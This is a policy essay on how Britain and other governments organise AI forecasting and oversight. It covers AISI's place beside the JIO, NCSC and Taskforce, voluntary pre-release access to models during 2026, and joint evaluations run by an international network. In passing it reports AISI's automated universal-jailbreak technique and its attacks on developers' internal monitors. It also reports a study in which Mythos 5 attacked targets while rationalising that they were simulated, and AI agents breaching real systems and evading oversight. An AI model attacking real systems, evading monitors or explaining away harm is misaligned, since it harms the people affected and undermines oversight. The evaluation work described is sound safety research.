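| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Directs AI strategy and spreads the use of AI in public services | Work on AI risks, with AISI and the NCSC |
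| AI Cabinet Committee | Brings ministers together to decide on AI's opportunities and dangers | Strategy, with the Taskforce |

The overlap is easiest to see on jobs. When AISI advertised for Strategic Awareness researchers in 2025, it listed labour-market effects among the subjects they might cover. Six weeks after AISI's trends report, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reviewed how AI's abilities were developing and what this might mean for workers. The Future of Work Unit was then meant to fill the gaps. Its job included advising on when to introduce new policies, according to Markson's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026).

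In June the unit became part of the AI Economics Institute (2026), a joint research body of the Treasury and DSIT that builds scenarios but does not set policy. More than 20 large companies have agreed to give it data on how they use AI at work. The institute has promised not to duplicate the work of others, such as universities and private firms, but it doesn't say how it will divide the subject with AISI. Burnham abolished DSIT six weeks after the institute opened.

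Foreign AI is another shared subject. The Joint Intelligence Organisation's *Principal Intelligence Analyst, Science & Technology* describes a post covering AI, quantum technology, space and engineering biology, as well as a region of the world. The analyst also writes intelligence highlights for the prime minister. The AI Security Institute's *Product Lead, Strategic Awareness* describes a post that includes writing rapid briefs for key decision makers, on subjects such as new models and the gap between open-weight and closed ones. The prime minister could therefore receive two notes about the same Chinese model from people who had not spoken to each other.

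AISI offered £85,000 to £95,000 for its post and the JIO offered £62,988 to £68,558, so a good AI specialist would probably rather apply to AISI. The JIO also accepts only British citizens who can pass Developed Vetting, and Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, has warned that clearance rules can keep experts out of classified discussions (GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). Moving trend tracking to the JIO might therefore give the work access to more secret intelligence but exclude some of the people best able to interpret it.

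Some overlap is useful. Estimating the threat takes both AISI's knowledge of what models can do and the NCSC's greater knowledge of what attackers do. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the two bodies were working out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

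The Government Office for Science looks further ahead. It published several scenarios for AI in 2030 shortly before the Bletchley summit of 2023, and could repeat the exercise without access to unreleased models. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, now chairs the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) explains that he reports directly to the prime minister, while the Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and to Narayan, the AI minister.

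Until recently it was unclear who coordinated this work. In February 2026 an MP or peer asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for a loss of control over AI. Narayan's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's research and a £27 million fund for alignment projects but named no coordinating mechanism. The AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham announced on 30 November and will chair, could become one. The Prime Minister's Office says the committee is meant to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, so it will need someone else to assess how large each is.

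### The Pentagon's steering committee

The US Congress gave a similar job to very senior officials. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the defence secretary to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, co-chair it. Eleven other named office-holders are also members, including the deputy heads of the armed services.

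The committee has to forecast how advanced AI will develop over several time horizons, including technologies that might lead to artificial general intelligence. It also has to assess how America's adversaries might use AI and how to defend against that, and work out how the Pentagon should adopt such systems while ensuring that people can override them. Congress wants a report by 31 January 2027 and wants the unclassified part made public. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

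People outside the Pentagon can't tell whether this is happening. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign as of 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and none had emerged by early December. The committee may be working quietly, since the Pentagon doesn't have to announce its meetings and the committee's report was not yet due.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee's work will be a formality, because Congress gave it no staff or budget and its members already have demanding jobs. The members may send subordinates who can write a report but can't settle a dispute between the army and the air force. The law requires the committee to meet only every three months, so it could meet just three or four times before it reports. If the length of hacking task that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow by more than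 half between meetings.

The Pentagon's earlier experience is discouraging. Its Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to coordinate the safe use of AI across the department. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office behind the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

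That office also lost its place near the top in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved its chief AI officer from under the deputy secretary to under the head of research and engineering (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*). A small unit can gain influence from a powerful patron, but one reorganisation can take it away. British forecasters working beside the prime minister would face the same risk.

The new committee at least has a meeting schedule set in law, which the working council lacked. Congress could make the committee more useful by funding a few full-time analysts. Its twelve generals and under secretaries would then only need to read the analysis, instead of writing it themselves alongside their other duties.

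### Close enough to be heard

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later led the CIA's estimates office, wrote in 1949 that analysts need to be close enough to policymakers to know what they are deciding, but not so close that they lose their own judgement. Analysts who are too distant may produce excellent work on questions that are no longer current, while those who are too close may start to find evidence for what the minister already wants to do.

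Britain's dossier on Iraqi weapons is an example of the second danger. Tony Blair's government published it in September 2002, drawing on the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the group of senior officials who agree intelligence assessments. Lord Butler's official review concluded in 2004 that the dossier had omitted important warnings about the limits of the intelligence, and that readers could have thought the evidence firmer than it was. Butler found no deliberate distortion. Each small change can seem reasonable to officials who are trying to make a strong public case, so good character alone is poor protection against this problem.

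Butler thought the committee's chair should be demonstrably beyond influence, and so probably in their last job before retirement. In 2005 the government created a professional head of intelligence analysis, who now oversees standards for more than 1,700 analysts. AISI's forecasters do not belong to a comparable profession.

The November letter uncomfortably resembles the dossier, because in both cases the government published its advisers' assessment to support a policy. The letter kept its expressions of doubt, which is an important difference. But AISI's directors now know that a prime minister may ask them to publish private advice on the day of a big announcement, so they might reasonably write the next letter with newspaper readers in mind.

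AI policy has already had a convenient number of its own. For almost two years, departments repeated that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy. In November 2026 Narayan acknowledged that the figure came from a report commissioned by Google, according to Stan's *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (2026). The government's own central estimate is £120 billion by 2030, which Narayan called hugely uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026) reports that ministers had had the lower estimate since at least November 2025. Departments could keep using the number they preferred without anyone putting pressure on an economist.

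AISI could now face pressure either to understate or to overstate AI progress. The AI Taskforce wants public services to adopt AI, so a frightening forecast would not help it. Burnham has promised to make AI safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency, and might not welcome news just before the summit that progress had slowed.

AISI's own arrangements put the independence of its analysis at some risk. The Strategic Awareness team helps to develop policy as well as writing briefs, and anyone who has spent months helping to design a policy will find it harder to report that the forecast behind it was wrong. The team's product lead also interviews the people who receive the briefs to find out how to improve them. This is sensible if it reveals that a minister misunderstood a graph, but less healthy if the team learns which conclusions readers like.

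The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre shows that analysts can stay independent inside an operational body. It is part of MI5, the domestic security service, and reports to MI5's head, but it makes its own assessments and sets the national terrorism threat level (MI5's *Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre*). AISI could give its forecasters the same independence. Ministers and the institute's directors could question a forecast, but only the forecasters could change it.

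### Would AISI's forecasters doubt AISI's tests?

Analysts who are independent of ministers can still be misled by their own assumptions. In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence explained away signs that Egypt was about to attack because it believed Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft. Politicians had not pushed it into this view. It was the country's dominant source of assessments, and few people were in a position to contradict it. Israel later strengthened the research arms of other agencies so that ministers would hear more than one opinion.

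A trend unit inside AISI could make a similar mistake about the institute's tests. If the tests showed AI models' hacking ability doubling every few months while the NCSC saw no change in real attacks, AISI's forecasters might conclude that criminals are slow to adopt new tools. The NCSC might answer that tests without human defenders exaggerate the danger. Either could be right, but the forecasters might favor the first explanation because they would hear it from their colleagues every day.

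AISI's record is partly reassuring, because the institute quickly revised its doubling-time estimate and published the set-up error in Zero Energy. But the revision made AISI's subject look more urgent. Outside evidence that the institute's numbers had been too alarming would be a harder test of its openness.

A less obvious bias affects what the unit chooses to follow. AISI's two best numerical indicators both concern hacking. A forecaster with a cyber range nearby will probably learn a good deal about hacking and less about whether AI is making citizens easier to manipulate.

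Moving the unit elsewhere in government would not solve this, because it would still depend on the same results. It would be cheaper to have someone outside AISI choose the best evidence against each major forecast and require the forecasters to answer it in writing. The JIO already runs "challenge" sessions with other agencies and foreign partners. METR could be the outside reviewer for forecasts that contain nothing secret.

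### One owner for each question

I would leave the tracking of AI's abilities with AISI, because moving it elsewhere would risk losing access to unpublished results and specialist staff. That seems a greater danger than AISI's biases, which outside challenge can reduce. But AISI need not be responsible for every question about AI's future. For each question, one body could be responsible for the answer and another for disputing it.

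| Question | Owner | Main challenger |
|---|---|---|
| What can frontier AI do, and how fast is it improving? | AISI | Outside evaluators such as METR |
| How are attackers using it? | NCSC | AISI |
| What are other states building? | JIO | AISI |
| What is AI doing to jobs and growth? | AI Economics Institute | University economists |
| What could the next decade look like? | Government Office for Science | AISI and the JIO |
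| What should the government do? | AI Cabinet Committee, with the Taskforce's help | Parliament |

The Taskforce should not be responsible for a forecast, because it has to deliver the strategy that an unfavourable forecast would cast doubt on. The AI Economics Institute can still model what happens if AI improves twice as fast as expected, but it should take the range of possible speeds from AISI. Otherwise, the Treasury and the NCSC could base their plans on different assumptions about AI progress.

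The owners would share data but write their judgements separately. If the JIO sees AISI's draft before forming a view, it will tend to follow that draft, and agreement between the two will be weaker evidence that they are right. The JIO aims for "a single, agreed view" on priority issues, which is convenient for a prime minister with little time but can hide a useful disagreement. American intelligence estimates include dissents. In 2002 the State Department's analysts dissented from the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and they were correct. A British brief could give the owner's answer first and the strongest objection in a paragraph below it.

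AISI can easily send test results to the JIO, but the JIO can't send secret reports to a researcher without the right clearance. AISI therefore needs a few people with Developed Vetting who can check its forecasts against the secret evidence, even if they can't tell their colleagues everything they find.

None of this should delay an urgent warning. If AISI discovers that a model can take over a well-defended network, it should tell the prime minister the same day, and the NCSC's objections can follow the next day.

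## Is voluntary access to models enough?

AISI can give the prime minister a same-day warning about a dangerous model only if the developer has let it test the model. No British law requires developers to provide this access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that requiring it would take legislation. The voluntary arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when Anthropic kept its latest model from the institute and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other models.

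### What each side gets from the agreements

AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of the year the two had published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since announced partnerships or continuing collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Microsoft agreement, from May 2026, covers tests of high-risk abilities, tests of safeguards and research on society's resilience to AI.

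Most frontier developers have also accepted voluntary principles agreed in Seoul. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie, a Labour supporter, writes that the companies promised to identify and manage risks, including by testing models before release, and to be open with governments about how they had done it. A company could keep that promise by testing its own models and sending ministers a summary, without showing AISI anything.

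Developers get free expert testing. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. These are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. A company would much rather have AISI find such a weakness than a criminal. AISI staff have also attacked AI companies' internal monitoring systems to see what those systems miss.

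The other benefit is credibility, because a company can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model. Even a worrying report can be good publicity. oliritchie notes that AISI's evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's growing abilities as much as its risks.

But giving AISI access to a model takes up engineers' time in the busy days before a launch and risks a leak. If AISI warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could also help a victim sue for negligence. oliritchie therefore expects companies to become less willing to share their models as the models become more dangerous, so a voluntary system would "fail when we need it most".

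### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved users. As Jones (2026) recounts in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the Financial Times then reported that the company had not submitted the model to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said that only some American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to give access to more partners in the US and abroad.

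Anthropic gave no reason for leaving AISI out, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). It also did not connect the decision with AISI's July incident, in which the earlier Mythos 5 had taken most of the harmful actions. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an embarrassing report, but outsiders could only guess at its reasons because a voluntary arrangement lets a company withdraw without explaining why.

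OpenAI was still cooperating. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, according to a Press Association story carried by AJ Bell. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the larger worry in Britain was that Washington would become the only place where frontier AI was reviewed. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the missing model, Burnham agreed that AI posed national security risks and added that it could also help keep people safe.

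On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request and that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

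The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks before, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

The request also raised the possibility that Anthropic's earlier decision, which had looked like the company's own choice, was deference to its government. Anthropic had already revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a Commerce Department directive. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release that month, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI still planned a limited release. By July the administration was dictating which companies could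 use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, described this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

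The Cabinet Office said the tests followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", so Britain seems to have regained access by negotiating. Neither announcement made clear whether American testers still go first. Access did return, at least for OpenAI's models, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its release in November.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but this counts only the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had already been out for 23 days when Politico published, so the full gap was 40 days. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were also already on the market. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) implies that AISI had not seen these three before launch. If so, the reversal came too late for them.

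### What AISI could still do

AISI kept working during the gap. On 28 September it published its results on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and three days later it described its new security measures. It had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident, so for most of September it could not have run all of them on Mythos 5.1 even with full access. The episode is therefore a limited test of what Britain loses when developers stop sharing models.

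| Work | What happens if developers stop sharing models early |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws while the developer can still fix them before launch | Stops |
| Testing models that only selected organisations can use | Stops, and may never become possible |
| Testing closed models on general sale | Continues, though a full test needs the developer to switch off the safeguards |
| Studying older closed models | Continues as long as the developer keeps them available |
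| Testing open-weight models | Continues |
| Tracking trends | Mostly continues, with the newest results late or missing |

Restricted models are the most serious gap in voluntary access. If a company puts a model on general sale, AISI can at least start testing it that day. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so AISI could not have gained access by waiting. Developers are most likely to restrict models whose abilities worry them, and those are the models a government would most want to examine.

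Studies of older models can still teach AISI a lot. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 23 October 2026) reports on simulated repeats of the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with bad justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved in similar ways. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think nothing was real.

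This work needs access to models, though not early access. Unlike an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, a closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can turn it off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June.

A short gap in access to new models does the least harm to trend tracking. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about a fifth in 40 days. A forecaster who missed the newest models for that long would have a slightly outdated figure but almost the same trend. After a year without access, the figure would be almost six times too low. Even then, the forecaster could use tests of publicly available models, the companies' own figures and incident reports. The missing results would matter most when a new model departs sharply from the trend, as Mythos Preview did in April.

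### The case for a legal duty

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". oliritchie wanted Burnham to keep that promise by creating a regulator for the models themselves, with compulsory testing before release, and argued that the Seoul principles already contain most of what the law would need.

The argument for rules on developers begins with AISI's lack of powers. oliritchie compares the institute to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and exits. Only the developer can fix some dangers, such as weak safeguards or a model that evades control, so rules for the people who use AI will not address those dangers. It is also simpler to ask a few developers to make their models resist jailbreaks than to ask thousands of businesses that buy the models and can't change them.

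Voluntary access also raises a problem of accountability. In April, Anthropic's executives chose which organisations could use Mythos, after talking to firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. AISI could examine the model, but the British government had no formal say in the access plan. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's early access as patronage that depended on the American companies and, officials now suspect, on the American government.

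Several politicians have raised the issue, though mostly to seek something other than a simple duty to share models. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering requirements in law (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. It would also require the government to monitor possible precursors, which would be difficult without access to frontier models. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty.

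The public seems to agree with them. oliritchie cites polls in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator and 85% thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe. But those questions were about regulation in general, and someone can want a regulator without having a view on whether AISI should see a model two weeks before its launch, or on what Britain should give up to get that access.

### The case against

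Developers may tell a regulator less than they tell a partner. Because of this risk, oliritchie would keep AISI separate from the regulator and strictly limit what the two could share. AISI already does not share companies' confidential information with existing regulators such as Ofcom, and financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

But a strict separation would be hard to maintain when it mattered. Suppose AISI found that a model could take over a well-defended network and the developer refused to delay the launch. If AISI kept quiet, the regulator would miss a danger that Parliament had set it up to prevent, but if AISI told the regulator, developers would treat the two as one body. The law would have to specify in advance which findings were serious enough to pass on.

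Parliament could instead pass a narrower law that has a minister or regulator make companies hand over their models, while keeping AISI's findings as confidential as they are now. This would protect most of the companies' trust in AISI, but a reluctant company could still deliver a model the night before launch, with its safeguards on and no engineer available to answer questions. A British law would therefore need to specify the kinds of access required, as the EU's rules do.

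Testers might also become less candid. An AISI researcher can now tell a developer that something looks odd before knowing what it means. If the same remark could stop a launch worth billions of pounds, lawyers on both sides would want to read it first. But testers who depend on developers' goodwill can also hold back, because they know a harsh report might lose them access to the next model. AISI's record here is fairly reassuring. It published its unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra while the American request was still in force, and its study of Mythos 5 came out 12 days after access returned. This is only partial evidence, because outsiders can't see what AISI decided not to publish.

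The hardest objection concerns the American government, and its strength depends on whether Washington makes a request or issues an order. In September it made a request, which companies may lawfully refuse. A British duty would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a good reason to do so, because they could have told the White House that British law left them no choice. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls, which bind American companies, and Parliament can't release a company from American law. A developer facing conflicting British and American laws would probably stop offering the model in Britain, and Washington could turn its next request into an order if a British law obstructed it.

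A further weakness is that a duty might not reach models that aren't sold in Britain, because the natural way to enforce it is to make testing a condition of sale there. Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model that started the dispute, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. The law would have covered Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models if the companies sold them in Britain.

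Keeping a model out would also hurt Britain, because the government uses frontier AI to defend its own systems. Two pilots have helped it find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. Developers know this, which makes a threat to bar their models less believable. oliritchie replies that access to the best models helps little against dangers where attack is much easier than defence, such as engineered viruses, and that the power to refuse a model would strengthen Britain's bargaining position even if it seldom used it. The second point is persuasive for a model with a close substitute, but much less so for one that is far ahead of its rivals.

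### What the government has proposed

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology. The written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) promised more use of frontier AI in the government's cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. It also promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services, could guard against new threats from AI.

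The changes under discussion would help to identify, report and review serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also try to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. Muncaster reported that the bill would be amended, but the Cabinet Office said only that the government would "explore" strengthening parts of it and work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations affected.

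None of this would require a developer to show AISI a model. A government learns from incident reports after something has gone wrong, while early testing is meant to find the problem first. Reporting would still fill a gap, because Australia waited months to learn that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare portal. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident. Baker added that companies also need to monitor their agents, or they will have nothing to report until weeks after an incident.

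American developers may soon be writing such reports anyway, because President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that they must report security incidents involving their models. If that rule takes effect, a similar British requirement would add little to their work, and Washington would have less reason to object to it than to a demand for the models themselves.

AISI took another approach on the same day as Narayan's statement with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the problems facing frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need and how AISI would work with industry to develop them. AISI is well placed to give this advice because it has tested models and safeguards from several competing companies, while each company knows mainly its own. A developer might adopt a recommended practice simply because it works, or because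 customers begin to ask for it.

The government is a large customer, so it could add some pressure without a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that can do the testing. This would widen AISI's job, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Advice and purchasing rules also have the least effect on a company that is behind its rivals and tempted to skip an expensive precaution. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he has no power to stop a developer from releasing one anyway.

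The paper warns that risks now emerge during development. The proposed legal duty would therefore come too late if it applied only just before release, since a company could already have been using the model for its own research for weeks. Applying the duty earlier would mean regulating what happens inside offices in California, where British powers are weakest.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

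Much of the disagreement is about how often voluntary access fails, which AISI could show by publishing a record for each major release. The record could list the date AISI asked for the model, the date it received it, whether the developer switched off the safeguards, and how many days remained before launch. AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra only about a week before launch. If the next ten major models all arrive with enough time for testing, September will look like an exception, but if two or three don't, it will be hard to argue that goodwill is enough.

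AISI could also report how many serious flaws it found before release and how many of them developers fixed in time, without describing the flaws. A high proportion of fixes would suggest that cooperation is working. But if a company released even one model despite an unresolved warning of grave danger, that would be a strong argument for a power to intervene, which a duty to share models would not provide by itself.

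The European Union offers the best comparison, because the same companies work with AISI voluntarily and are subject to enforcement by the EU's AI Office. If the AI Office receives models later than AISI, with less help from the developers' engineers, there will be some evidence for the objection to compulsion. If the AI Office's formal demands reveal serious problems that the companies had not told AISI about, the case for a British law will be much stronger.

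None of this would show what happens when two governments disagree. To learn that, Britain should watch for the first time the AI Office demands a model that the White House has asked the developer to hold back. If the developer hands it over, a British duty to provide access could work too, at least when the White House has only made a request. If the developer refuses despite the threat of a large fine, a British law would probably achieve little without an agreement between Britain and the United States.

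## Which work should governments share, divide or repeat?

Even if Britain and the United States agreed on access to models, they would still have to decide who tests what. In the last weeks before a launch, a developer can help only a few outside teams, and every government is short of good evaluators. Having ten institutes build the same test would be wasteful, but if only one institute tests a model and makes a mistake, nobody else can catch it.

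### When a second team is worth having

Checking a result usually costs far less than building a test. A government can do a useful check by running an existing range such as Zero Energy, reading the transcripts and looking for mistakes. Building its own copy of the range would mostly waste money.

The value of that check depends on whether the two teams tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each team has a probability *p* of missing a danger that is really there, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one team's mistake tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both miss the danger is:

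p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both teams fail by coincidence, and the rest is the extra risk from shared causes, such as a bug in software both teams use. If each team misses a danger 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. If their errors are identical, both miss it 20% of the time, so adding the second team does not reduce the chance of missing the danger.

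Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for government institutes, but shared tools and settings would raise it. Two teams that use the same range also share its setup errors, and if they copy each other's token limit, they will underrate the same models.

A less skilled team can therefore be the better check. Suppose the first team misses 20% of dangers and the second misses 40%, but they work so differently that their errors are independent. Both then miss a danger 8% of the time. If both teams missed 20% and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss a danger 12% of the time.

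Extra teams also bring extra false alarms. If two independent teams each wrongly report a danger 10% of the time, a government that acts on either team's report will be misled 19% of the time. When two teams disagree, they should compare transcripts before anyone briefs a minister.

### The International Network

Institutes cooperate mostly through an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations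 driven forward*.

Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* that Britain had led the calls to drop the old name. A technical name probably also suits the Americans, who had already removed "safety" from their own institute's name. As coordinator, Britain leads the drafting of common guidance, but the announcement gives it no authority over other members. The American centre, CAISI, hosted the meeting where members agreed to the name change. Two months later, its parent agency, NIST, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

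In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should, among other things, decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report how uncertain the results are and consider different languages. Few scientists would object to these points, but the members had not agreed on what evaluators should keep secret, what they should do first when money is short, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

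In July, the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives more detailed advice. The guide covers tests that a computer marks, often with another AI model as the judge. It recommends that evaluators try out prompts on one part of the questions and keep a separate part, typically 20–30%, for the final score. Otherwise they may tune their prompts to the questions used for scoring. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, the company hosting it and every setting, so that another team can trace a surprising result.

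The guide does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents and what models tend to do, although much of its advice would help with agents too. It is therefore of little help to a minister who wants to know what Zero Energy means. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

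### What the joint tests found

The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public benchmarks in order to compare methods, and they met weekly to discuss the results.

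The best evidence so far that institutes should not all test in the same way comes from three institutes' scores for the same model on school-level maths problems. Singapore's institute at first scored the model at 89.9%, while the US institute got 96.4% and the UK institute 94.8%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would have agreed on a score about six points too low.

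Scores on a reading test differed more, and no bug explained the gap. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions it gave the model, while the other two used only basic instructions. The American score is a better guide to the model's best performance, and the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get.

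Singapore led the next exercise, in early 2025, which tested whether safeguards work in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaking, and used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, with slightly different computing set-ups.

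The safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with results within about 10 to 15 points of the English ones. An AI judge marked the answers, then people checked them and disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, often because the model had given a warning and then the harmful information anyway. In Japanese, this disagreement was larger than the typical gap between English and other languages, so an institute without Japanese speakers could have confidently published a badly mistaken result.

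Translation caused other problems. The Canadian team found that some copyright prompts made no sense in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright since 2016. A model that helped someone copy the poem would have failed the test, even though copying it was legal there.

Australia took part in international testing of AI models nine months before it announced its own institute. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that the country relied on researchers at the national science agency, a university and several smaller organisations. A country can evidently contribute useful work before it has decided where to house its institute.

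The last exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. The agents behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks with one model and 23% with the other. The AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

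Britain led the hacking tests in the same exercise. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia started with the same settings on two sets of puzzles, then each varied different settings to see which affected the results. Rewording the instructions or taking away a tool made little difference. More randomness in the output worsened one model's results but not the other's. Ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five.

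Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference either. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but it was repeating itself, and more tokens did not help. By the following spring AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens. An evaluator who had treated the 2025 finding as a general rule would have seriously underestimated the newer model. Joint exercises on method therefore need repeating as models change.

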